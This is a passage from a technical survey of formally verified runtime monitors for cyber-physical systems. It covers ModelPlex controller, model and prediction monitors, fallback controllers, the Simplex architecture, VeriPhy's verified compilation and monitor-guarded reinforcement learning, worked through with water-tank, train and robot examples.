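Like the model monitor theorem, this one does not depend on how the software made its decision, so nobody has to inspect the code or the weights. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) treats each control decision as an untrusted suggestion. Only the monitor condition and the fallback are then critical for safety. Both are simpler than the controller, and engineers can often keep them when they rewrite the controller or move it to other hardware.

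This changes what needs to be proved for learned components. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the runtime layer is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make that controller fully verifiable.

The black box still has to meet two conditions: it must not overwrite the memory where the monitor stores its values, and it must produce its output in time. A network that takes three seconds to choose a permitted flow passes the controller monitor, and only the next model check detects the delay, because the clock exceeds ε. The system's usefulness also depends on the black box. If a network were so badly trained that the monitor rejected every output, the tank would be safe, but the fallback controller would always be in control.

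### Both monitors in one simulation

Mitsch and Platzer tested both monitors in the simulation described earlier, in which an unmodelled inflow disturbed a one-litre tank. Before the disturbance, they used an unsafe controller that set the inflow by the same rule in each of the first three two-second cycles. The tank had enough room for the water in the first two cycles but not in the third, at t = 4, so the controller monitor rejected that command before it reached the valve. The fallback controller drained the tank, and normal operation then continued until t = 12.

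At that point the disturbance changed the plant's equation to x′ = f + 1/20. The envelope allowed the commanded flow, so the controller monitor raised no alarm. The model monitor raised one at t = 14.

With only the model monitor, the unsafe command at t = 4 would have gone unnoticed for another cycle, while the water was already rising. Mitsch and Platzer chose both faults themselves and report a single run, so the simulation illustrates the monitors' separate roles but does not estimate how often either monitor would fail in practice. They also mention that the model monitor could run directly after the decision too and catch the unsafe command then, but its formula is longer than that check requires.

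### How large the monitors are and how long they take to derive

Mitsch and Platzer used their 2016 method in KeYmaera X to derive controller monitors for four existing case studies, and compared the results with those of their 2014 method in the older prover. They measured a monitor's size by counting its arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The last column below gives the time the older prover took to recheck its finished monitor, divided by the time KeYmaera X took to derive its own monitor from start to finish.

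| Case study | Operators, 2016 method | Operators, 2014 method | Recheck time relative to new derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 20 | about 16 times |
| Cruise control | 78 | 84 | more than 300 times |
| Ground robot | 108 | 121 | more than 40 times |
| Variable speed limit | 163 | 2,452 | about 98 times |

The older method looks better in this table than it was, because its sizes for the first three systems were measured after the external algebra program had simplified the formulas. Before simplification, the tank's monitor was about twice as long, and the monitors for cruise control and the robot were about ten times as long. Simplification didn't shorten the speed limit monitor, so 2,452 is its raw size. KeYmaera X derived all four monitors without human help and needed no recheck.

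The new method's speed depends mostly on how the prover finds its next step. One version searches the whole formula after every step for the next piece of program to remove, while in the other each step determines where the next one applies. Averaged over 20 runs, the second version was about three times as fast for the tank and the robot, seven times as fast for cruise control and fourteen times as fast for the speed limit. Even so, the robot's monitor took 78 times as long to derive as the tank's.

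Model monitors are usually much larger than controller monitors because they also describe the plant. With the 2016 method, the tank's model monitor has 58 operators and its controller monitor has 12. With the older method, the model monitor for cruise control has 1,111 operators and the controller monitor has 84, while the model monitor for the speed limit has 19,850. The 2016 method generally improves on the older one, but the older method produced a smaller model monitor for the tank, with 32 operators.

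A processor can still evaluate the longest of the new controller monitors far faster than a car or a robot needs a decision.

### The fallback controller

When a suggestion fails the test, something else must drive the valve or the brake, and the replacement must be safe in every state in which the system might need it. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, state this as a formula that engineers can prove in advance:

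J → [x⁺ := fallback(x)] ctrlMon(x, x⁺)

Here ctrlMon is the final arithmetic form of the controller monitor. The formula means that from any state inside the invariant, the fallback's choice passes the same test the untrusted controller has to pass. A fallback that satisfies the formula needs no further safety argument, because the theorem about the controller monitor also applies to its decisions.

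For the tank, the constant choice f = 0 is a valid fallback, and for the train, full braking is. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second with 220 metres left, and a neural network outputs a command to accelerate. The monitor rejects the command because accelerating requires 241 metres, and the train brakes. The network can choose again in the next cycle. Such a fallback always exists if the envelope allows at least one action in every state of the invariant, as Kabra and colleagues require.

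Fallbacks that satisfy the formula can still differ in quality. Draining the tank at full rate and shutting both valves each satisfy it whenever the tank is not empty. The formula does not distinguish between them because it assumes that the plant behaves as modelled. If the inlet leaks, only draining helps. Once the plant has deviated from the model, whether a fallback keeps the system safe depends on the size of the deviation.

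### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller, a simple safe one and a rule for switching between them, is older than ModelPlex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while the system runs. Researchers later used it for security and for systems with deep learning or reinforcement learning. It suits neural networks, as it did experimental controllers, because the operator wants their performance without having to rely on them for safety.

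In Simplex, the engineer is responsible for the switching rule, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* points out that each use case needs its own. If the rule switches too late, even a perfect safe controller cannot prevent an accident. In the train example, a rule that hands over to the brakes with 190 metres left at 20 metres per second switches too late. ModelPlex derives the switching condition from the safety proof, so the prover rather than the engineer computes the 241 metres. The same proof covers the fallback controller, whereas Simplex assumes that someone has verified the safe controller by other means.

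The two approaches also differ in what they check. Mitsch and Platzer describe Simplex as reacting to timing faults and violations of the controller's specification. Related methods derive their switching rules from a model of the plant but assume that the real plant complies with it. The controller monitor alone would also miss deviations from the model, as the disturbance at t = 12 showed, but the model monitor detects them. A smaller difference is that the controller monitor checks each decision separately. It replaces a single command with a default and does not need to track which controller is active.

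Aerospace engineers call this pattern runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for mission-critical engineering, traces its development from Simplex to flight control and spacecraft autonomy. It extends the pattern from a single control loop to a hierarchy. Learned agents make proposals, validated components such as orbit propagators and detect-and-avoid algorithms form the trusted tier, and a rules engine decides between them.

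Aviation authorities do not treat a monitor as a substitute for work on the learned component. *GURU* cites guidance from the European and American regulators and a process standard that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing. Both place learned components in a development lifecycle with independent verification. The theorem about the controller monitor does not depend on such a process, because it holds for any black box. A regulator may still want one, because the theorem covers only safety as the model defines it, and a passenger aircraft that constantly flies on its fallback controller would be unacceptable.

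The performance of the trusted part limits the approach in practice. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck for autonomous vehicles. It proposes letting the learned components and the safety monitors exchange information while preserving the formal guarantees. In the tank and the train, the bottleneck is mild because the envelope is close to the physical limit. With a poor sensor or a crude model of other drivers, the envelope has to shrink, so the fallback takes over more often.

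### From a formula to machine code

The monitor is still a formula over real numbers. If a programmer writes the tank's condition in C, the program will round its numbers, so for some inputs it may accept a flow that the formula rejects. The programmer may also make a mistake. The VeriPhy toolchain addresses both problems. It takes a verified model and an untrusted controller and produces an executable program, with proofs that the safety result is preserved at every step of the translation.

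Bohrer and colleagues demonstrate it on a small robot that drives towards an obstacle at distance d. In each cycle of at most ε seconds the robot may drive at any speed v from 0 to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. In words, it may drive if a full cycle at top speed would not bring it past the obstacle. Apart from sign conditions on the constants, the controller monitor is

((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

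With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a cycle of 0.22 seconds, the threshold εV is 5.5 centimetres.

VeriPhy first builds a sandbox, a program that surrounds the untrusted controller. The sandbox reads the sensors and checks the initial condition. It then repeatedly calls the controller, tests the suggested command, uses the fallback v = 0 if the test fails, sends the resulting command to the motors, reads the sensors again, and tests whether the new readings fit the plant. KeYmaera X proves that every run of this program is safe.

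The last test is looser than the model monitor of the tank. An exact test would require d⁺ = d − v·t⁺, and a real distance sensor would violate it in nearly every cycle. VeriPhy's plant monitor requires only

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

which means that the robot still has room for the rest of the cycle. This is enough for the safety proof and tolerates noise, but it also delays some warnings. A robot that was 30 centimetres away and has driven at 25 centimetres per second for 0.2 seconds should be at 25 centimetres. The loose test accepts any reading from half a centimetre upwards, including one of 5 centimetres because somebody pushed the obstacle towards the robot.

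### Arithmetic that errs on the safe side

VeriPhy next replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers, as Mitsch and Platzer proposed for ModelPlex monitors. The program rounds the bounds of sums and products outwards, so the true value always lies inside the interval. If a result is too large for 32 bits, the program replaces the bound with a special value for infinity, which is imprecise but correct. Ordinary machine arithmetic would wrap around to a wrong number.

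A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown. Suppose rounding has left the tank's flow limit somewhere between 499 and 501 millilitres per second. A flow of 400 is certainly permitted and a flow of 600 is certainly not, but for 500 the result is unknown. The sandbox treats an unknown result from the controller monitor as a failure and uses the fallback, and it treats an unknown result from the plant monitor as a violation. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, that a formula that is true for the intervals is also true for the real numbers inside them.

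The final step turns the sandbox into a program in CakeML, a functional programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that compiled code behaves as the source program does. Bohrer and colleagues proved in a third prover, HOL4, that the CakeML program implements the sandbox. The complete chain of proofs establishes that if the machine code runs without reporting a violation or exhausting its memory, the real state represented by its numbers is safe.

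### What the robot experiments measured

The test robot was a GoPiGo3, a commercial kit with a Raspberry Pi computer, two motors and a laser distance sensor whose readings were off by up to 3 centimetres. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's driver was slow. Bohrer and colleagues placed the robot 75 centimetres from an obstacle and let it drive at 10 to 25 centimetres per second. The program stored distances in micrometres. The largest needed only 20 of the 32 bits, so overflow was not a concern.

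The robot was tested with two untrusted controllers. One kept to the chosen speed and stopped in time. The other suddenly switched to top speed near the obstacle, and the controller monitor rejected its commands. The fallback controller took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped close to its new position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

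In additional simulations, the plant monitor accepted small sensor disturbances and reported large ones. It also reported an obstacle that deliberately moved into the robot's path. After such a report, the program leaves its verified loop. The user's own code may then attempt a rescue, but no proof covers it.

In the experiments, cautious arithmetic and strict monitors did not make the robot stop all the time, which is a practical concern with this approach. But this robot was an easy case. It drove in a straight line and slowly enough to stop within 2.5 centimetres, so the model's assumption of instant stopping was nearly true.

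The 2019 waypoint study used a harder model, in which a vehicle accelerates and follows curved paths. It was tested only in AirSim, a simulator whose physics the researchers had not written to match their model. Bohrer and colleagues widened the ideal path by a tolerance, so that imperfect steering still counted as compliant. They also proved that the vehicle can always complete its route, since a proof of safety alone would also cover a vehicle that never moves. The simulated vehicle stayed within the tolerance under several ordinary controllers, but the more aggressively a controller drove, the more often it broke the model's assumptions. To keep the sandbox's guarantee, a fast controller therefore has to slow down, or the modeller has to allow a wider tolerance and a wider road.

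### What remains to be trusted

VeriPhy removes the need to trust the monitor's code, the largest item that would otherwise have to be taken on trust. It also reduces the dependence on KeYmaera X. The prover exports its proof, which has about 200,000 steps for the sandboxes in the study, and a separate checker, itself verified in Isabelle/HOL, rechecks it. This takes 6.5 seconds for the robot.

Bohrer and colleagues still have to trust some logical tools: the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines of code), the translation of definitions between the two, a handwritten parser for the exported proofs, and the solver that decides formulas of real arithmetic. An error in any of these tools could invalidate the result, but each is either a general tool that many other projects use and test or is small enough to inspect. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the untrusted controller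 cannot write into the sandbox's memory.

The proof is weaker where the sandbox connects to the physical world. The sandbox communicates with the robot through six external functions that the user writes in C, such as those that read the sensors and set the motor speed. The proof assumes that these functions meet their specifications exactly. The sensor function, for example, is assumed to return the true distance, but the real sensor was off by up to 3 centimetres. Intervals could represent this error, but the verified program stores each reading as an exact point. The researchers therefore added a safety margin of about 3 centimetres, which worked well but is not covered by the proof.

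### Verified monitor code outside ModelPlex

Other groups have since verified monitor code with less effort. Copilot is a language for writing monitors, and its compiler translates them into C. NASA uses it on experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks the compiler's output. For each monitor, it proves that the C program and the original specification call the same alarm functions with the same arguments at every time step, whatever the inputs. It also proves either that the C program never crashes or that it crashes only when the specification does.

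This approach checks each translation separately and leaves the compiler unverified. Bohrer and colleagues rejected it in 2018 because such checks can be brittle. Scott and colleagues chose it because a verified compiler like CakeML takes several people several years to build. They finished in just under a year. Their check found errors in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrectly generated code. In one case, the specification defined the sign of zero as 0, but the C code returned 1. A monitor that relied on this function could have missed an alarm or raised a false one, and testing would have revealed the error only with an input of exactly zero.

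CopilotVerifier covers only the last part of VeriPhy's chain. Its proof starts from a condition that an engineer has written, such as a temperature limit. It does not show that respecting this condition keeps the vehicle safe, which Scott and colleagues treat as a separate task. Both parts matter for an aircraft, because certification requires an argument that human auditors can follow for every piece of deployed code, and civil aviation guidance already accepts formal proofs as evidence.

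*From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) also starts from a verified model, as VeriPhy does, but uses timed automata, which are simpler. They describe a system by discrete states and clocks, and the model checker UPPAAL can verify them automatically. The method translates such a model into a Go program and adds monitors for its timing conditions. In a case study on an industrial control system, these monitors detected delays caused by older, unverified components. Clocks are the only continuous quantities in a timed automaton, so such a monitor could enforce the water tank's time limit t ≤ ε but could not predict the water level.

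## Prediction under disturbance and incomplete measurement

When the model monitor raises an alarm, a fallback controller takes over. The fallback has a safety proof, but that proof relies on the plant model that has just failed. Suppose the one-litre tank holds 0.95 litres when the monitor detects an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 litres per second. The fallback controller shuts both valves, which is safe according to its proof, but the unmodelled inflow continues and the tank starts to overflow after one second.

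Two theorems in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) show how serious this objection is. The first guarantees recovery from a bad control decision, because the fallback replaces the decision before it has any physical effect. The second guarantees recovery from a plant deviation only if the fallback acts at the start of the cycle in which the deviation begins and the plant then follows the model. By the time the alarm sounds, that cycle is over and the plant may still be deviating.

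The system therefore has to allow for a deviation before it happens, which is the purpose of the prediction monitor. After the controller chooses an action and before the valve moves, the monitor tests whether that action would keep the system inside the invariant until the next cycle, even if the plant deviated from its model by up to a stated bound. If the test fails, the fallback takes over while the system is still safely inside the invariant.

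### The disturbed plant

To express the deviation, Mitsch and Platzer replace the plant's differential equation with a range of possible rates. If δ is the largest deviation in litres per second, the disturbed plant of the tank is

{t′ = 1, f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

The deviation may change from moment to moment as long as it stays between −δ and δ. The prediction monitor adds one condition about this plant to the controller monitor:

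⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ H ∧ [disturbed plant] J)

The formula needs both a diamond and a box modality. The diamond requires only that at least one run of the modelled controller produce the decision, because the envelope allows more than one choice. Since no one controls the disturbance, the box requires that J hold after every run of the disturbed plant.

In the theorem, ν is again the state in which the controller starts, and μ is the state after its decision. If ν satisfies J and the pair (ν, μ) satisfies the formula, then every state that the disturbed plant can reach from μ satisfies J. This holds because, when the pair satisfies the formula, the modelled controller can reach a state that has the recorded values and from which every disturbed run stays inside J. Since μ has those values, every disturbed run from μ also stays inside J.

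The theorem covers the time between measurements, when the model monitor can miss a surge, because the disturbed plant may also stop at any moment up to ε. If surges are bounded by 0.05 litres per second, a surge can add at most 0.1 litres in a two-second cycle, and the prediction monitor's check already includes that amount.

For the tank, the new condition reduces to simple arithmetic. After s seconds, the level is at most x + (f⁺ + δ)·s, and this expression is largest at the start or at the end of the cycle. J holds at the start, so the monitor only needs to check the end:

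x + (f⁺ + δ)·ε ≤ m, or equivalently f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

For a tank with m = 1 litre, ε = 2 seconds and x = 0.2 litres, the controller monitor allows an inflow of up to 0.4 litres per second. With δ = 0.05, the prediction monitor allows only 0.35. An inflow of 0.38 passes the controller monitor, and if the plant follows its model, the level rises to 0.96 litres. Under the full disturbance, the real inflow would be 0.43 and the level would reach 1.06 litres, so the prediction monitor rejects the command.

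This largely answers the objection. If the deviation stayed within the bound, the system is still inside the invariant when the model monitor raises its alarm, so the fallback starts from a state its proof covers. The simulation described earlier had no prediction monitor, so the fallback succeeded only because the disturbance happened to be small.

### A fallback that withstands the disturbance

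The fallback's command also has to pass the prediction monitor, because the next cycle may bring another disturbance. A fallback that satisfies the controller monitor can still fail the prediction monitor. For example, shutting both valves sets f⁺ = 0, which passes only if (m − x)/ε is at least δ. In the one-litre tank, this holds up to a level of 0.9 litres. Above that, the fallback has to drain at least as fast as the disturbance could fill. Draining at the full rate of one litre per second passes at every level.

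The train has no such reserve. Its invariant assumes brakes that slow it at 1 metre per second squared, and full braking is the strongest command available. Suppose the real brakes may be weaker by up to 0.2 metres per second squared. A train travelling at 16 metres per second with 130 metres left satisfies the invariant, since it needs 128 metres to stop. After one second of weak braking, it would be travelling at 15.2 metres per second with 114.4 metres left, but the invariant would require more than 115.5 metres. Full braking therefore fails the prediction monitor, and so does every other command.

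Engineers have to prove separately that some action will pass the prediction monitor, because the theorem does not guarantee it. They do this by choosing an invariant that the fallback preserves under the disturbance. For the train, this means computing the braking distance with a deceleration of 0.8. At 20 metres per second, the train needs 250 metres to stop instead of 200, and full braking passes the monitor from any state in this smaller invariant.

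### Why the deviation needs a bound

Without a limit on the deviation, no monitor can guarantee safety. Even if someone recorded the water level every millisecond, infinitely many curves would pass through the recorded points, and some of them would rise above one litre between readings. More frequent readings would not change this, because the water could always rise and fall faster. Mitsch and Platzer refer to a known result that evaluating a hybrid system at separate points cannot determine which states it reaches, and that an approximation with a uniform error requires a known bound on the rates of change.

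The bound also has to be small compared with what the controller can do. When the tank is full, the prediction monitor requires a flow of −δ or less. The drain removes at most one litre per second, so if δ were larger than 1, no command would pass. The model monitor and the controller monitor would still detect deviations at the readings and start the fallback as early as possible, but nobody could prove that this was early enough.

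### Conditions for automatic synthesis

Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always construct the prediction monitor if the model meets the conditions already given for the model monitor (no inner loops and a differential equation that the prover can solve) and two more:

- The deviation is added to the modelled rate, and its bound does not depend on the plant's state.
- The invariant and the plant's domain constraint contain only arithmetic and comparisons.

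Under the same conditions, an algorithm can also decide whether a given arithmetic formula is a correct monitor.

The condition on the deviation lets the prover draw a tube around the undisturbed solution. For the tank, the undisturbed solution is x + f·t, and the edges of the tube are x + (f − δ)·t and x + (f + δ)·t. The upper edge rises at f + δ, the fastest the water can rise, so no path crosses it. The prover then only has to use arithmetic to find the conditions under which the whole tube lies inside J. The theorem does not cover a disturbance that grows with the water level, although a prover may still find a suitable tube with human help.

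The evaluation is much narrower than this result. In 2016, Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor only for the water tank. They used the older prover, as KeYmaera X could not yet handle the differential inequalities that describe a disturbed plant, and carried out 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand. The monitor's formula has 43 operators, more than either of the tank's other two monitors derived by the same method.

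### Imprecise sensors, clocks and valves

Sensors are imprecise, clocks drift and valves don't deliver exactly the commanded flow. Engineers include these expected errors in the verified model so that the monitor reacts only to larger ones.

Mitsch and Platzer do this for the tank with three constants. The level reading x̂ differs from the true level by at most u, the controller's clock runs slow by at most a fraction c, and the real inflow is at most d times the commanded one. The controller's limit becomes

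f ≤ (m − x̂ − u)·(1 − c)/(d·ε)

Suppose the measured level in the one-litre tank is 0.2 litres, with u = 0.05, c = 0.1 and d = 1.1. The limit falls from 0.4 to about 0.307 litres per second. In the worst case, the tank holds 0.25 litres, the valve delivers 0.3375 litres per second, and the slow clock lengthens the cycle to 2.22 seconds. The valve then adds 0.75 litres, which fills the tank exactly.

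A monitor derived from this model checks whether some disturbance and some clock drift within the limits could explain the readings. Searching through every possible fluctuation of the flow would be hard, so the proof replaces the fluctuating disturbance with a constant average. If a constant disturbance explains the change, the model has a run that produces it, and the monitor can accept the step.

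The 2018 paper treats such hidden quantities more generally. When a car's wheels slip, its actual acceleration can differ from the one its controller commanded, and the controller can only infer the difference afterwards from the change in speed. The monitor therefore places an existential quantifier over the true acceleration and checks whether any permitted value fits the observed speeds. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a step that passes this test preserves the invariant, provided that the invariant does not refer to the hidden value.

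The same paper shows how to derive model monitors for plants whose equations have no solution in polynomial form, which the 2016 method could not do. A safety proof for such a plant typically shows that its motion stays within a region, without computing the exact path. The newer method's monitor checks only whether the measured state lies in that region. It accepts some motions that the differential equation excludes, but the safety proof does not depend on excluding them.

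### Readings that hide a slow drift

If a sensor may be off by up to Δ, the controller must choose an action that is safe for every true level within Δ of the reading, but the monitor checks only whether some true level within Δ of the first reading could have led to some true level within Δ of the second. If it required this of every such pair of levels, it would reject most ordinary steps.

For the tank, the second reading may differ from the prediction by up to 2Δ, because each reading may be off by Δ. The controller needs a larger margin of 3Δ, because the true level may be Δ above the current reading, the next reading may also be Δ too high, and every level within Δ of that next reading must still be safe. The largest permitted inflow is therefore (m − x̂ − 3Δ)/ε. With Δ = 0.02 and a reading of 0.2 litres, it is 0.37 litres per second.

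Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the controller keeps such a margin, the sensor stays within its stated error, and every pair of readings passes, the true state remains inside the invariant. But a slow drift can go undetected even when every pair of readings is plausible. Suppose an unmodelled leak adds 0.01 litres per second to the tank. Each cycle ends 0.02 litres above the prediction, which is within the tolerance of 0.04, so the monitor never raises an alarm even though the model is wrong. After ten cycles, 0.2 litres of unexplained water have entered the tank. The tank does not overflow, because the controller starts each cycle from a fresh reading and keeps its margin.

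Mitsch and Platzer show the same effect in an example with two aircraft. The model assumes that the other aircraft flies at a constant speed of 0.5, and the sensor may be off by up to Δ = 0.1. The true speed begins to drift at the sixth time step, but the monitor raises an alarm only at step eight, when the reading jumps by more than 0.2. A safety argument that covers several steps must allow for all the drift that could have gone undetected, which is up to 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps. After ten steps this is 2.2, more than four times the aircraft's speed, and a controller that allowed for that much drift could hardly manoeuvre.

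A rolling state estimator keeps the range of true values consistent with all readings so far. In each cycle, it shifts the range by the predicted change and then removes the values inconsistent with the new reading. In a model that follows its equation exactly, the range never widens, and varied readings usually narrow it.

For the leaking tank, suppose the sensor happens to read correctly. At first, the true level may lie anywhere within 0.02 litres of the reading. After the first cycle, the range extends from 0.02 litres below the new reading to the reading itself. After the second, only the value 0.02 litres below the reading remains. No value fits in the third cycle, so the monitor raises an alarm after 0.06 litres of unexplained water. The estimator tolerates a total mismatch of 2Δ over the whole history, whereas the pairwise monitor tolerates that much in every cycle.

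The estimator cannot determine whether the water or the sensor is drifting, because both produce the same readings. It also cannot detect a sensor that has been wrong by the same amount from the start. Small persistent errors can still cause an alarm, and a leak of only 0.001 litres per cycle does so after 41 cycles. Engineers can prevent such alarms by adding a disturbance to the plant model. The range then grows a little in each cycle, and the estimator accepts any drift consistent with the disturbance.

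Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations of 50 cycles and averaged the results over 100 runs. They knew at each step whether the system had deviated from its model. When all variables were measurable, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, 94% of the steps that the tank's monitor accepted actually fit the model, and the monitor accepted 93% of the steps that fit. For the train, these figures were 100% and 98%. The missed deviations are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that an accepted step is safe but not that it fits the model exactly.

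Sensor error also makes the formulas longer. The tank's monitor grows from 19 operators to 100. The monitor for a robot that avoids obstacles has 10,980 operators, and an attempt to simplify it ran out of time. Deriving the monitor took about half an hour, but this happens before the robot starts.

### Choosing the bound from recordings

All these results take the bounds as given, and a proof cannot tell an engineer how much a particular valve leaks. The numbers have to come from measurements. Reachset conformance is a systematic way of choosing them. The reachable set of a model is the set of all outputs it can produce at a given time, and a model is reachset-conformant if this set always contains every output the real system can produce:

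for every test case and every time step k: Yₖ(real system) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

Here a test case consists of an initial state and a sequence of inputs, and Yₖ is the reachable set at step k. If the model's reachable sets contain no unsafe state, the real system cannot reach one either.

The condition is weaker than requiring one run of the model to reproduce an entire recording. Suppose the model of the tank has a constant leak of unknown size, between 0 and 0.05 litres per second, while the real leak starts and stops. No single run of the model reproduces this, but the real level always lies between the lowest and highest levels the model can reach. That is enough for a safety condition on the water level. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) states that the weaker condition allows simpler models and smaller disturbance sets.

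The method finds the disturbance sets by solving an optimisation problem that makes the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every recorded measurement inside them. The disturbance sets must be large enough to account for the recordings, but sets that are too large make the safety analysis useless. The method can shift the centre of a set as well as scale its width. Suppose five recorded cycles of the tank show average deviations of −0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 litres per second. A range centred on zero would have to extend from −0.05 to 0.05, but a range centred on 0.02 only has to extend from −0.01 to 0.05. The upper limit, which matters for an overflow, is the same in both cases, but the shifted range shows that the valve tends to let in too much.

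When the equations are known and only the disturbance sets are missing, Lützow and Althoff compute the sets with a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If some parameters or the equations themselves are unknown, the problem is much harder. They then search for a good solution that contains all the measurements, without a guarantee that it is the best.

Longer recordings help distinguish a bad sensor from a bad valve. If each reading can be off by 0.02 litres, the flow calculated from two readings over a two-second cycle can be off by up to 0.02 litres per second. Over ten cycles, the first and last readings still contribute at most 0.04 litres of error, while a leak of 0.01 litres per second contributes 0.2 litres.

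Such recordings do not fully establish the bound that the prediction monitor needs, for two reasons. First, as Lützow and Althoff state, one can check conformance for finitely many samples but cannot prove it in general from them. Second, their method compares the model and the system at discrete time steps, so the recordings give the average deviation over a step. The prediction monitor needs a bound at every moment, and a short surge between two samples cannot be detected from the average. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines conformance over a continuous interval of time, but a real sensor still delivers separate readings. Engineers therefore also need some physical knowledge, such as the largest flow that the supply pipe can carry.

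### False alarms and missed deviations

A larger bound covers more of what the plant might do, but it leaves the controller less freedom. The table shows this for the one-litre tank with a two-second cycle. The last column assumes that the model monitor tolerates the same deviation as the prediction monitor.

| Bound δ (litres per second) | Largest inflow allowed at 0.2 litres | Highest level at which both valves may stay shut | Unexplained water per cycle that causes no alarm |
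|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 litre | none |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.96 litres | 0.04 litres |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.90 litres | 0.10 litres |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 litres | 0.40 litres |

With a bound of 0.02, a leak of 0.05 litres per second triggers the model monitor after one cycle, but the tank may overflow before the alarm because the prediction monitor does not fully account for the leak. With a bound of 0.05, the same leak causes no alarm and no overflow. A deviation that the model monitor misses is therefore harmless as long as the prediction monitor accounts for it. It is dangerous for the model monitor to accept larger deviations than the prediction monitor accounts for, because the system can then leave the invariant without warning.

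Recordings make this choice harder because reachset conformance has to contain every measurement. If one of a thousand recorded cycles shows a deviation of 0.2, the bound rises to 0.2, and the controller has to start draining at 0.6 litres. The outlier may come from a faulty reading, in which case much of the tank's capacity goes unused needlessly. It may also be a real surge that occurs once in a thousand cycles. Deleting it would then reduce the fallback's interventions, but the guarantee would fail about every half hour.

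Recent work accepts this problem and states the guarantee as a probability. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) calibrate the disturbance sets so that they contain the true behaviour with a statistical guarantee. They also prove that connecting models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves conformance. A manufacturer can therefore measure each component separately and combine the results. For four components with three variants each, this takes 12 analyses instead of one for each of the 81 combinations.

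They demonstrate the method on a test bench for car brakes. One model covers all the operating conditions and hardware variants, and they model a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. When a supplier changes a part, the engineers first enlarge the disturbance set as a precaution and later recalibrate it with new measurements. In a system with a prediction monitor, such a change would also alter δ, so the engineers would have to recheck that the fallback can withstand the disturbance.

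The prediction monitor's theorem assumes that the deviation never exceeds δ, so a statistical bound cannot be used in it directly. If the bound holds with a probability of 99.9% in each two-second cycle, independently of the other cycles, the probability that it holds throughout an hour (1,800 cycles) is only about 17%. Not every violation leads to an accident, since the tank may be half empty at the time. But a useful guarantee has to cover a whole run or a stated period rather than a single cycle.

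### Learned plant models

When the physics is too complicated for hand-written equations, engineers can train a neural network to predict the plant's behaviour. Such a model has no solution that a prover can express, so it does not meet the conditions for automatic monitor synthesis. Engineers can still compute sets that contain all its possible predictions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a tool that computes these sets for learned plant models and learned controllers together, quickly enough to use the results during training.

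These sets describe what the network predicts, and the real plant may behave differently. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) estimates this difference using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error margins by comparing a model's predictions with held-out measurements. The prediction errors on new measurements will fall within these margins with a chosen probability. Adding the margins to the reachable sets makes it possible to verify, at a chosen confidence level, that the system is likely to stay safe over a fixed number of steps. The margins serve the same purpose as δ, but they can be narrow where the network predicts well and wide where it doesn't.

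Conformal prediction assumes that new measurements resemble those used for calibration. A controller that keeps learning can violate this assumption by steering the plant into states that the calibration data hardly cover. If the tank's old controller never filled it above 0.7 litres, the recordings contain little information about how the inlet valve behaves at 0.95 litres. A new controller that uses more of the tank's capacity will often keep the water near that level, where the tank has the least room for error and the margins from the old recordings may be too narrow.

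## Reinforcement learning restricted by monitors

Controllers that keep learning usually do so by reinforcement learning. The learning program, called an agent, tries an action and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward over time. The agent doesn't have to be told how the plant works, but it learns what a harmful action does mainly by taking it. Unsafe actions are acceptable in a simulator but not on a railway, and training can involve millions of them, according to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

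A controller monitor can prevent such actions during training, because its theorem holds for any black box, including one whose policy changes in every cycle. The proof supplies a set of safe actions, and the agent learns which of them earns the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm called justified speculative control. When a model monitor fails, this algorithm lets the agent try any action, whereas the sandboxes described so far hand over to a fallback controller.

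### How justified speculative control works

In each cycle, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. The model monitor checks whether the verified model can explain the change from the previous state to the current one, given the last action.
2. If it can, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor in the current state.
3. If it cannot, the agent chooses among all actions.
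4. The plant responds, and the agent uses the new state and the reward to update its policy.

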